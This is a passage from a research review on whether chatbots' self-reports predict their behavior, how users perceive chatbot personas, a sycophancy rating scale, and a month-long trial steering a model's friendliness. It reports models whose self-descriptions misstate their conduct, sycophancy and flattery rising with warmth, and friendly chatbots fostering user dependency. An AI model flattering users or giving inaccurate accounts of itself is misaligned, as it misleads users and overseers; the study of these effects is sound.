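The evidence for this is weak. The confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero, so the shortfall could be due to chance. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 was statistically significant (p = .042), but it was one of five possible comparisons and would not have been significant after correcting for that. People also rated far fewer replies than the judges did, and noise alone would lower their correlation. Correcting for unreliability raises it from .18 to .26. This is a good reason for developers to check their judges against people, but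 it doesn't establish that judges have this bias.

The judges also agreed more on some factors than others. Their ratings correlated with one another at .83 on average for guardedness but only .32 for deference, possibly because it is unclear what counts as deferring to a user who has asked for an opinion.

### Why 25 models are too few

Although the study collected about a quarter of a million questionnaire answers, its correlations are based on only 25 models. With a sample that small, two unrelated measures will show a correlation of .40 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Contreras calculates that he would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of .40.

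In practice he had fewer than 25 independent cases, because several developers contributed more than one model and models from the same developer tend to have similar training. OpenAI contributed four, and without them the verbosity items grouped together slightly differently.

The choice of prompts may also matter. When Contreras used only the four prompts written for each factor, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings rose to .35 for guardedness and fell to −.42 for responsiveness. Neither figure is very trustworthy, because each model had only six to nine ratings on these prompts and the reliability of the responsiveness ratings was about zero. Still, a larger set of prompts could plausibly change the result for a particular factor.

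An earlier version of the paper also contained a scoring error that averaged together items running in opposite directions. Fixing it removed a positive correlation for guardedness and weakened the evidence against the judges, but the overall gap between self-report and behavior remained. The average correlation is more certain than the result for any one factor because its confidence interval is narrow (−.07 to .18). For these models and prompts, at least, the questionnaire was not a good general guide to behavior.

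### Changing the self-description

If a model's self-description reflected what drives its behavior, you might expect changing one to change the other. Han and colleagues tested this with personas in a study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

The researchers first gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-control, without assigning a persona, and then gave them tasks from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many cards to turn over when most win points and a few lose them. Others measured stereotyped associations, sycophancy, and whether the model's confidence in its factual answers was justified. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest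 Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of all its links in the human direction.

Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable, or to be self-controlled, and checked whether they could detect the persona from a model's scores. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the agreeable persona by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. The researchers tried three ways of writing the persona, and the highest figure for sycophancy was about 1.4. The self-controlled persona likewise changed the models' self-ratings of self-control but had no reliable effect on how they played the card game.

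The models may still have described themselves accurately, because the sycophancy test uses moral dilemmas with no correct answer, and an agreeable person can politely stick to an opinion about one. But a company that gives its chatbot a friendly persona shouldn't assume from questionnaire answers that the chatbot's decisions have changed too.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

A misleading score for agreeableness is mostly harmless, but one for prejudice could persuade a developer to release a biased model. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with what the models did when asked for help.

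To measure sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted words associated with gender stereotypes. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighborhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race, then compared how well-off the neighborhoods were. To measure morality, they had the models give advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice favored.

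The tests passed some of the usual checks. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47), as people do. Most models also gave fairly consistent answers when the researchers reworded the statements. Their answers were much less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, which should make no difference. One small Qwen model kept only 19% of its answers to the sexism test.

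Correlations between the models' test scores and their behavior on the tasks were either weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to score better on racism but make more unequal housing recommendations.

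Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women sets off a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. This seems likely, since the statements in such tests are easy to recognize as offensive. The negative correlations are limited evidence, however, because the researchers used one task for each test, and counting words is a narrow way to measure sexism. Another task might have given a different ranking of the same models.

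### Questions about a specific intention

The best reply to these findings comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that includes most of the people who ran the persona study. They point out that even in people, Big Five scores predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. They also note that in earlier studies the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. A model's answers might match its behavior more closely if the questions were more specific and the model could still see its answers during the task.

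The study's questions draw on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict what people will do. The theory holds that your intention to do something depends on your attitude toward it, what you think others expect of you, and how much control you think you have. The intention then predicts the action. Questions in this tradition name the action and the situation. A researcher asks whether you intend to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, rather than whether you are cautious in general. In people, intentions measured this way correlate about .47 with behavior.

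Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models questions of this kind about four tasks similar to those in the persona study. Honesty here means that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and implicit bias means stereotyped associations. They ran every model many times with different settings and checked whether the runs with stronger intentions also showed more of the matching behavior. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behavior in one type of session matched its behavior in the other under the same settings.

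| Task | Link in the same conversation | Link across separate conversations | Repeatability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation between self-descriptions and behavior for honesty, sycophancy and the card game was .40, which is in the range psychologists find for people. Under the same conditions, the correlation for the best Big Five trait for each of these tasks was only .06 or .07. So the choice of questions makes a large difference, and earlier researchers had used questions that were unlikely to work. But the results varied a lot between models. Across all four tasks, the average correlation was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

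### A shared cause or a hint in the text

A correlation between a model's self-descriptions and its behavior within one conversation can arise in two ways. First, training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both. In that case, the model would behave the same way even if it had not been asked to describe itself.

The other is priming, in which the questionnaire is still in context and influences what the model does in the task. The questionnaire came in two opposite versions. For sycophancy, one was about relying on independent judgment and the other about deferring when uncertain. Models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about without being told to, so the questionnaire acted more like an instruction than a measurement.

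Moving the task to a new conversation removes the priming but not any shared cause. Most of the link for honesty remained, which suggests a stable tendency behind it. The link for sycophancy disappeared, so it was probably due to priming. The card game result is hard to interpret because the link was weak to begin with and the drop was not statistically significant.

The link for implicit bias also remained, but it was reversed. When models expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased, they made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. They suspect that safety training has changed what models say about bias more than the associations they make. That would also fit the negative correlations that Jung and colleagues found for sexism and racism.

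The near-zero repeatability of sycophancy helps explain why its link disappeared. If a behavior's reliability is zero, the ceiling from the correction for unreliability is also zero, and no questionnaire could predict the behavior, however good the questions or honest the answers. The failure for sycophancy therefore reflects the behavior's low repeatability more than the quality of the self-report.

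All of these figures concern variation within a model. Kocielnik and colleagues say that differences between models in self-report do correlate with differences in behavior, so questionnaires can help people choose between models. Contreras tested more models with different questions and found little sign of this correlation. Neither sample is large enough to settle the disagreement.

Personas didn't restore the links between self-reports and behavior either. Giving each model 30 character descriptions made its self-reports more repeatable across conversations in three quarters of the cases. But the correlation for sycophancy only rose from −.07 to .09, and the one for honesty fell from .53 to .38. Averaged over all the tasks, nine of the 11 models had no clear positive link across separate conversations, and none of those nine gained one with personas.

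Kocielnik and colleagues have shown that self-report can work better than the other studies suggest. Contreras's statements describe particular habits rather than particular requests, so they were still fairly general. Asking a model what it would say to someone who plans to boil a steak might have predicted its reply much better. However, a researcher who knows the request that precisely can send it to the model and read the reply, which takes about as much effort as asking the question. Asking about specific intentions would be most useful for behavior that is rare or hard to test, but it is not yet known whether the answers predict such behavior.

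### Judging a model by its advice

Psychologists and employers have long used situational judgment tests as an alternative to asking people about themselves. In these tests, a person is given a realistic situation and chooses between courses of action. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers adapted this method to models, using situations in which people ask a chatbot for advice.

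The researchers began with statements from standard questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion". They reworded each one as a tendency in giving advice, then had a language model write scenarios with two possible actions, one that fits the trait and one that goes against it. For example, an employee who dislikes a plan might be wondering whether to object in a meeting or wait. Three people checked every scenario. The model being tested wrote an ordinary reply, without being shown the two actions as multiple-choice options, and a judge model decided which action the reply recommended. Identifying the recommended action is easier for a judge than rating something as vague as responsiveness, but the judge's decisions still need to be checked against people's.

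The researchers also asked ten people from a pool of 550 which action they would recommend in each scenario, and compared their choices with those of 25 models. When all ten agreed, the largest models almost always agreed with them. When eight agreed, these models chose the majority's action a little over 80% of the time. Small models often did no better than chance.

When people were evenly divided, the models still strongly favored one action, and leading models differed in which action they favored. These scenarios may be the most informative about character because they have no obvious right answer for every model to give. A test where all the models agree with everyone else can show that they are competent, but can't be used to tell them apart.

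A model that disagrees with the majority may sometimes be giving better advice. But some of the disagreements form a pattern. Models recommended emotional openness at work where most people preferred composure, and keeping the peace in disputes where most people would have stood their ground.

Because each scenario comes from a questionnaire statement, the researchers could also compare a model's advice with its self-report on the same trait. Models often rated themselves low on impulsiveness, but their advice tended to be impulsive. In some scenarios where a tempting offer was about to expire, their advice was to act immediately, while most people would have checked the practical details first.

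## How 500 chatbots were perceived by the people who used them

In an earlier study, the raters had talked to the chatbots themselves, unlike those who rated replies for Contreras. For *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots with designed personalities, had each one answer personality inventories, and had one person talk to each and rate it. The inventories agreed closely with one another but only weakly with users' impressions. The study first appeared in November 2024, and COLM, a conference on language models, published a revised version in 2025.

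All 500 chatbots ran on GPT-4o, so any differences by design came from their instructions. Each instruction set one Big Five trait to a high or low level, using five adjectives such as "extremely kind", and left the other four alone. The researchers drew ten sets of adjectives for each level of each trait and combined them with five tasks: interviewing someone for a job, helping a public service worker with a difficult day, comforting someone in distress, planning a trip, and explaining a complex topic. After eight or nine turns, the user rated the chatbot on a 15-item Big Five inventory and filled in a standard questionnaire about the experience.

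### Personalities that users barely noticed

The chatbots answered three inventories of different lengths, and their scores on any two of them had an average correlation of at least .85. This mostly shows that GPT-4o followed its instructions, because every question came with a description of the chatbot's personality and an instruction to answer accordingly. A chatbot described as extremely energetic could agree that it was energetic on any inventory, so the high correlation is weaker evidence for the inventories than it would normally be.

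The table compares the 50 chatbots told to be high on each trait with the 50 told to be low. The gaps are in points on a five-point scale, averaged over the five tasks.

| Trait | Gap in self-reports | Gap in users' ratings | Correlation of self-reports with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.4 | 2.4 | .58 |
| Neuroticism | 3.8 | 1.0 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 0.6 | .25 |
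| Openness | 3.6 | 0.5 | .23 |
| Extraversion | 3.6 | 0.7 | .20 |

Users could easily tell a kind chatbot from a rude one, but the other designed personality differences showed up much less in their ratings than in the chatbots' self-reports. The low correlations could be partly due to noise, because only one person rated each chatbot after one short conversation. But noise roughly cancels out in an average of 50 ratings, so it can't explain why the average differences were so much smaller in users' ratings.

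For comparison, Zou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's self-ratings correlated .36 on average with other people's ratings of them. The chatbots' correlations were higher than that for agreeableness and slightly or clearly lower for every other trait, even though their extreme personalities should have been easier to recognize.

GPT-4o's usual manner may have persisted despite its instructions. Chatbots told to be careless still averaged 3.5 for conscientiousness, above the midpoint of the scale, and chatbots told to be neurotic averaged only 2.8 for neuroticism. A developer who relied on the chatbots' self-reports would have thought these instructions worked much better than they did.

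In a later study, Contreras found an even weaker match in models with no assigned personality, so the result seems less likely to be a peculiarity of role-play. Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona barely affected sycophancy, so a friendly persona may change a chatbot's tone, which users notice, more than its decisions. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) found that ratings by several observer models match people's judgments better than self-reports do, which makes them a cheaper alternative to asking users.

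### A trait needs an occasion

The correlation between the chatbots' self-reports and users' ratings varied by task, except for agreeableness, where it was between .54 and .60 in all five tasks. For conscientiousness, it was .47 in public service, .39 in travel planning and .28 in job interviews, but only .03 in tutoring and −.03 in social support.

The users in this task didn't perceive the designed difference in conscientiousness. They gave an average rating of 3.93 to the chatbots told to be conscientious and 3.97 to those told not to be. The correlation is negative but near zero, and with 100 chatbots per task its margin of error is about .2 in either direction, so it doesn't show that careful chatbots seemed careless.

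Zou and colleagues suggest that someone who wants comfort may not welcome attention to details and rules. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot has few chances to be organized or sloppy when it comforts someone. Planning a trip gives it many more, and users can notice mistakes such as a missing hotel for the second night. In travel planning, users rated the conscientious chatbots 4.6 and the careless ones 3.2. Researchers who tested only social support would have concluded that the instruction had no effect.

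### Do good impressions make a good conversation?

Users' impressions of the chatbots' personalities were closely related to how much they liked the conversation. In travel planning, satisfaction correlated .76 with perceived conscientiousness and .71 with perceived agreeableness. The chatbots' self-reports barely predicted satisfaction, with correlations between −.16 and .19 across all traits and tasks.

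The same person rated both the chatbot and the conversation within a few minutes, so the ratings don't establish that agreeable chatbots give people better conversations. Someone who enjoyed planning a trip may have rated the chatbot as kinder and more careful for that reason. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one good quality improves a person's judgment of the others.

In travel planning, self-reported agreeableness correlated .60 with perceived agreeableness, which correlated .71 with satisfaction. If chatbots designed to be agreeable seemed more agreeable and pleased users for that reason alone, self-reported agreeableness should have correlated about .60 × .71 = .43 with satisfaction, but the actual correlation was .08. For conscientiousness, the same calculation gives .30, but the actual correlation was .04. A halo effect is the more likely explanation because the shortfall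 appears for both traits, though agreeable chatbots might have had some drawback that canceled out their appeal.

*Robots with Attitudes* (2025) found a similar pattern among people who read a chat with either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot. They also rated the agreeable one as more intelligent, conscientious and emotionally stable. Its replies may have been better in some of these ways, but one instruction probably didn't improve all of them.

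Users' impressions have some value despite halo effects. Users distinguished between the five traits somewhat better than the chatbots' self-reports did. The average correlation between different traits, ignoring its sign, was .39 in users' ratings and over .50 in the self-reports. But users can't use their own satisfaction to confirm their impression of a chatbot, because the two aren't independent.

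### Impressions, feelings and donations

An impression is a user's judgment about the chatbot, whereas an effect is a change in the user. In the tutoring task, Zou and colleagues asked people what the chatbot was like and how they found the conversation, but didn't test what they had learned. A user could rate a patient, well-organized tutor highly and remember nothing from the lesson the next day.

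In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) measured people's impressions, feelings and donation decisions in one experiment. They had 360 people from the EU and the UK chat for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. They randomly assigned each person to one of eight chatbot personas, each of which was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Afterwards, people received a virtual €10 and decided how much to give.

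The researchers first tested whether 193 other people could recognize the personas. About 89% correctly identified whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, and 74% whether it was emotional or rational. Only 59% recognized whether it was authoritative or submissive. When the chatbot was supposed to be both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter noticed that it was submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident.

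In the main experiment, the choice of persona explained about 18% of the variation in people's mood, 8% in how competent they thought the chatbot was, and 4% in donations. Donations didn't differ significantly between the eight personas. The pessimistic chatbots left people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and less competent, yet they received slightly more money. That difference was borderline significant (p = .05) and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations.

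If you compare individual people instead of personas, the result looks quite different. For each extra point of trust in the chatbot, people gave €0.97 more, and for each extra point of perceived competence they gave €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If those impressions had determined what people gave, the pessimistic chatbots should have received about €0.55 less:

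0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

They received no less, so the link between trust and giving probably has another explanation. Generous people may also be more trusting. People rated the chatbot after deciding on their donation, so some may have rated it highly to justify their gift. Random assignment protects the comparison between personas from these problems, but it doesn't protect the comparison between people who trusted the chatbot more and those who trusted it less.

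Genç and colleagues suggest that the gloomy chatbots made people feel bad and that giving made them feel better. This is a known but disputed theory of why people help, and the researchers didn't test whether mood was responsible. They also warn that companies could use such chatbots to manipulate people. The study provides good evidence that a persona can make people feel worse, but only weak evidence that this makes money. People were giving away virtual money, and nobody decided without a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether any of the eight personas raised donations.

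### How to test a rating scale

Rehani and colleagues built and tested their sycophancy scale in several steps.

They began with dictionary definitions and earlier research, from which they derived nine themes and 30 statements. In the first study, people read a conversation and rated the chatbot on all 30. The researchers then used factor analysis to find and drop the statements that didn't fit. Statements about whether the chatbot seemed sincere, for example, had inconsistent relationships with the rest. A second study with new conversations reduced the scale to eight statements in three groups, or facets:

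- Uncritical agreement: supporting the user's viewpoint, and not disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: excessive flattery, eagerness to please, and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

A third study checked that the same facets appeared with different people and conversations. Three facets fitted the ratings much better than a single quality would have, although one standard measure of fit was slightly outside the usual limit.

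In the second study, the chatbots instructed to flatter averaged 4.09 out of 5 and those instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.6, so the averages were about 2.32 standard deviations apart (d = 2.32). If scores follow a bell curve, guessing from one person's rating which kind of chatbot that person had read would be right about 88% of the time. In the third study, d was 1.57, and the guess would be right about 78% of the time.

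Both effects are very large, but the difference between the chatbots was also very large. Commercial models that nobody has told to flatter or argue will usually be much more alike, so it isn't clear how well the scale can rank them.

The three facets related differently to trust. In both studies, people trusted a chatbot more if it seemed excited (correlations of .24 and .25) and less if it seemed obsequious (−.26 and −.34). Uncritical agreement was almost uncorrelated with trust (−.01 and .02). Whether people would want to use the chatbot followed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the total score would miss this, because the positive and negative correlations mostly cancel out.

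Excitement may not belong in the scale. A chatbot can be excited about your business plan and still tell you that the plan will lose money. The flattering chatbots also differed from the challenging ones far less in excitement (d = 0.46) than in agreement (d = 2.17) or obsequiousness (d = 1.85).

Rehani and colleagues then had GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people had, and the researchers concluded that automated raters can replace human ones. The excitement ratings are a reason for caution, because people's ratings of flattering and challenging chatbots differed by only about 0.4 points on average, while the models' differed by 1.9 to 2.2. Noise in people's ratings can't explain a gap that large between the averages. The models may have judged whether a chatbot was sycophantic overall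 and adjusted their ratings of every facet to match, which would be a halo effect of their own.

People in these studies read someone else's conversation, and the scale still needs testing with people who rate their own. Flattery is probably harder to notice when it is directed at you. If you believe you were right in a quarrel, a chatbot that agrees with you may seem perceptive rather than sycophantic.

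### What users can check

Users also form impressions of things they can't observe. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, built a companion chatbot called Lita and had nine colleagues use it for about a month. Lita started conversations as well as replying, and stored notes about its users and itself. Companion chatbots often claim to remember people or to have been changed by the relationship. The researchers compared such claims with users' ratings and the system's records.

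The nine users read a self-portrait of Lita and rated seven statements condensed from its notes. They agreed with 72% of the claims about its tastes and style, but with 22% of the claims about its relationship with others. One stylistic claim was that Lita was sensitive to sound. The records supported this, since words about sound appeared in 18.2% of Lita's unprompted messages and 3.5% of the users' messages. Only one user agreed that conversations had changed Lita.

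Memory was harder for users to judge. Lita had one store for facts about users, one for patterns in their behavior, and one for notes about itself. The first worked and kept all 253 facts. The other two were supposed to combine similar notes and give more weight to those that recurred. They never did, because the program compared notes by splitting them into words at the spaces, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. As a result, Lita discarded 296 of its 402 observations about users' behavior. It kept 12 of 61 for the person who talked to it most, and 10 of 15 for the person who talked to it least.

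Users rated Lita's memory of past conversations fairly well, at 67% of the scale range. They rated its understanding of their interests exactly at the midpoint, even though the store meant to support that understanding had never worked properly. Ikeda and Ishikawa think users give credit for the memories that come up and can't see the ones that are lost. This is plausible, but some observations did survive, so the rating may have been fair. Nine colleagues who mostly had short conversations are too few to settle the question. The questionnaire was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare each person's rating with what Lita had kept about them.

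The same distinction helps explain when impressions are useful evidence about character. Users can judge well whether a chatbot is rude, gloomy or wordy, because they see these qualities in its replies. They can also say whether they felt understood, which nobody could determine from a record of the system. But they can't observe how they would have thought or acted without the chatbot. Someone who talked to the sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' trial could truthfully report that the conversation had helped, but couldn't know that a different chatbot would have made them more likely to apologize. A favorable rating after one chat is even weaker evidence of benefit over weeks of use.

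## A month of conversation with chatbots set to different levels of friendliness

Users can't tell how a different chatbot would have affected them, but researchers can find out with a randomized trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial with one model set to five levels of friendliness. The friendlier versions made people more attached to the chatbot and more inclined to think that AI is conscious, but had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

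The researchers call this kind of friendliness "relationship-seeking". A highly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user and shows an interest in the relationship. A chatbot at the other extreme is cold and formal, and behaves like a tool.

### Steering vectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations pushes the model's replies in a particular direction:

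new activations = activations + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it friendlier and a negative λ makes it colder. Since λ can be any number, researchers can adjust the model's friendliness in small steps, as they would the dose of a drug.

To find v, Kirk and colleagues had three models write thousands of test conversations, each with a friendly reply and a cold one. They trained v on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, so that adding v made the friendly reply more likely and the cold one less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. They trained 32 vectors, for different layers and two sizes of model, and kept the one that changed friendliness a lot while leaving the text coherent. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different strengths, and the friendliness they perceived rose roughly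 linearly with λ.

Instructing the model to be friendly, as Zou and colleagues did with their 500 chatbots, would have been easier, but users can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool, the friendliness scores of models with written personas shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered Llama's scores shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Llama without the vector was about as easy to redirect as the models with personas, so the stability came from the vector. Users could therefore override the λ = 0 version more easily than the others, which is one reason the main analysis leaves it out and compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones.

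The vector also gave finer control over friendliness. Each unit of λ raised the score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in written instructions raised it by 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. That comparison is less convincing because the vector was used on a different model.

Steering a model to be friendlier can also change other traits, even when the strength is precisely controlled. The steered model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. Most of the other abilities that Kirk and colleagues tested, such as mathematics and coding, stayed within 2% to 5% of normal over the range they used in the trial. Other researchers have found the same link between warmth and sycophancy. Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, reports that models retrained to be warm made more factual errors and agreed more often with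 users' false beliefs. Flattery may therefore explain some of the effects that friendliness had on people in the trial.

### The two trials

The main trial ran in spring 2025 with UK adults recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

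The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss their emotions and personal lives, and the other half to debate UK policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Finally, they randomized whether the chatbot had a memory, which consisted of summaries of earlier conversations.

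A separate group of 1,506 people, randomly assigned in the same way, had a single session with the chatbot. About 87% of them answered a follow-up survey after a month without further sessions.

The table shows the main trial's results for friendliness. The figures are points on scales from 0 to 100, except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Friendly versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.9 |
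| Finding the chatbot likeable | +7.4 |
| Finding it engaging | +5.4 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for advice or problems | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thinking that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
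| Thinking that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | −0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.05 SD (not significant) |

### Mood and liking

People who discussed emotional topics rated their mood just before and just after each conversation. The friendly versions improved mood slightly more than the cold ones did, but the improvement from the friendly versions shrank by 0.12 points per session, or more than two points over the month.

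Engagement followed a similar course. After the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this mainly as people getting used to friendliness, but that accounts for only about half of it. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, that closes the gap by:

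19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points

So people also came to enjoy the cold chatbot more as they got to know it. In either case, developers who ask users for first impressions, as is common in training, will overestimate how much those users would value friendliness after a month.

People enjoyed the friendly versions of the chatbot more than the cold ones, but rated both almost equally helpful at every stage.

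### Attachment and the goodbye test

The researchers measured separation distress once a week by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The friendly versions raised it by 6 points.

Ratings like this can reflect politeness or a wish to please the researchers, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behavior. After the last session, they told people that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra. In the main trial, 44% chose to say goodbye. They had reported far more separation distress than the people who left (66 points against 36), which is some evidence that the weekly question measured a real feeling.

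However, the friendly versions didn't receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. Goodbyes were most common for a moderately friendly chatbot, but also fairly common for the coldest one. The researchers suspect that people were curious about how such a formal system would respond. If so, some were disappointed, as 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. Goodbyes were the only behavioral measure of attachment, and they support the idea that friendliness creates attachment less strongly than the ratings do.

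In the single-session study, 28% of participants said goodbye. A month of use doubled the odds of doing so, from 0.39 to 0.78, which raised the probability by a little over half, to about 44%. Kirk and colleagues write that this made people twice as likely to say goodbye, but that is true only of the odds.

### Beliefs about AI

Friendliness had its largest effect on whether people saw their chatbot as a friend or a tool. Most people in every group still leaned toward "tool", and their view had settled by the end of the first week.

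The questions about consciousness concerned AI assistants in general. Friendliness affected how conscious they seemed to participants (+11.0) about twice as much as it affected belief that they were conscious (+4.9). Most participants remained skeptical. Still, a five-point change in a belief about all AI systems is notable given that it came from the tone of one chatbot in brief daily chats. A single session produced no such change a month later.

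### Emotional and social health

People answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of friendliness ran from −0.10 to +0.06 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.04 to +0.13 for social health. The trial found no clear difference, and it largely ruled out even a small average effect (0.2 standard deviations) in either direction, at least within a month.

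The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. The policy group's emotional health was 0.16 standard deviations higher than theirs, and the emotional group's was about the same. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people who talked about their feelings may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This is reasonable, but it relies on a comparison between two studies, and it isn't obvious why debating policy with a chatbot would make anyone feel better.

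### The peak at moderate friendliness

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes as the dose increases. To allow for bends in the curve, Kirk and colleagues fitted an equation with powers of λ:

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

If only b₁ differed from zero, each step up in friendliness would change the outcome by the same amount. For liking and attachment, b₁ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative. A negative b₂ lowers the outcome at both extremes, and a negative b₃ lowers it at the friendly end and raises it at the cold end. Together, the two negative coefficients bend the curve downward at high friendliness, so people liked a moderately friendly chatbot best.

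The single figures in the table don't show this. With invented coefficients of 10, −4 and −5, the five versions, from coldest to friendliest, would score −9, −5.4, 0, +3.4 and +1 relative to the unsteered model. The two friendly versions average 2.2 and the two cold ones −7.2, a gap of 9.4 points in favor of friendliness. But the friendliest version does worse than the moderately friendly one, and most of the gap comes from people's dislike of the cold versions. b₂ doesn't affect the gap, because λ² is the same for +1 and −1.

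The trial tested only two friendly settings, so the exact level of friendliness at which enjoyment peaked depends on the fitted curve. Belief that AI is conscious rose in a straight line as friendliness increased, so making a chatbot too friendly could reduce how much people enjoy it and still strengthen that belief.

The researchers gave 100 models from 2023 to 2025 the same 100 prompts and scored the friendliness of their replies to see how real products compared with the steered Llama. Average friendliness rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched the steered Llama at λ = 0.27. Developers were moving toward the part of the curve where liking and attachment are both high.

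### When wanting parts from liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two normally go together, but in addiction a person can want something without liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues think they found a mild form of this. Over the month, the friendly chatbots became less engaging and people felt less understood by them. But separation distress rose by about two points a week with every version, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones.

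Separation distress may not measure wanting. Most of the rise came in the fourth week, when the conversations were about to end for good, and people can be sad when an evening class ends without craving more of it. The question about seeking AI companionship in future is closer to wanting, and the friendly versions had a clear effect on the answers. But those answers are stated intentions, and nobody followed up to see what people did.

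The researchers also looked for the pattern in individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month, which gives four combinations:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.4% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But some people would fall into this group even if the two trends were unrelated. Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 42.5%, so you would expect 29% (0.682 × 0.425) to show both by chance. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

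### One additional person in 20

The comparison between versions is more informative than the overall percentage. Epidemiologists use the "number needed to harm" to describe how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk when exposed − risk when not exposed)

Kirk and colleagues report that for every 20 people who had a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the dependency pattern. Their figures imply that about 26% of people with a friendly chatbot showed it and about 21% of people with a cold one:

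1 / (0.26 − 0.21) = 20

The same calculation gives 28 for emotional conversations compared with political ones, and 12 for emotional conversations with a friendly chatbot compared with political conversations with a cold one.

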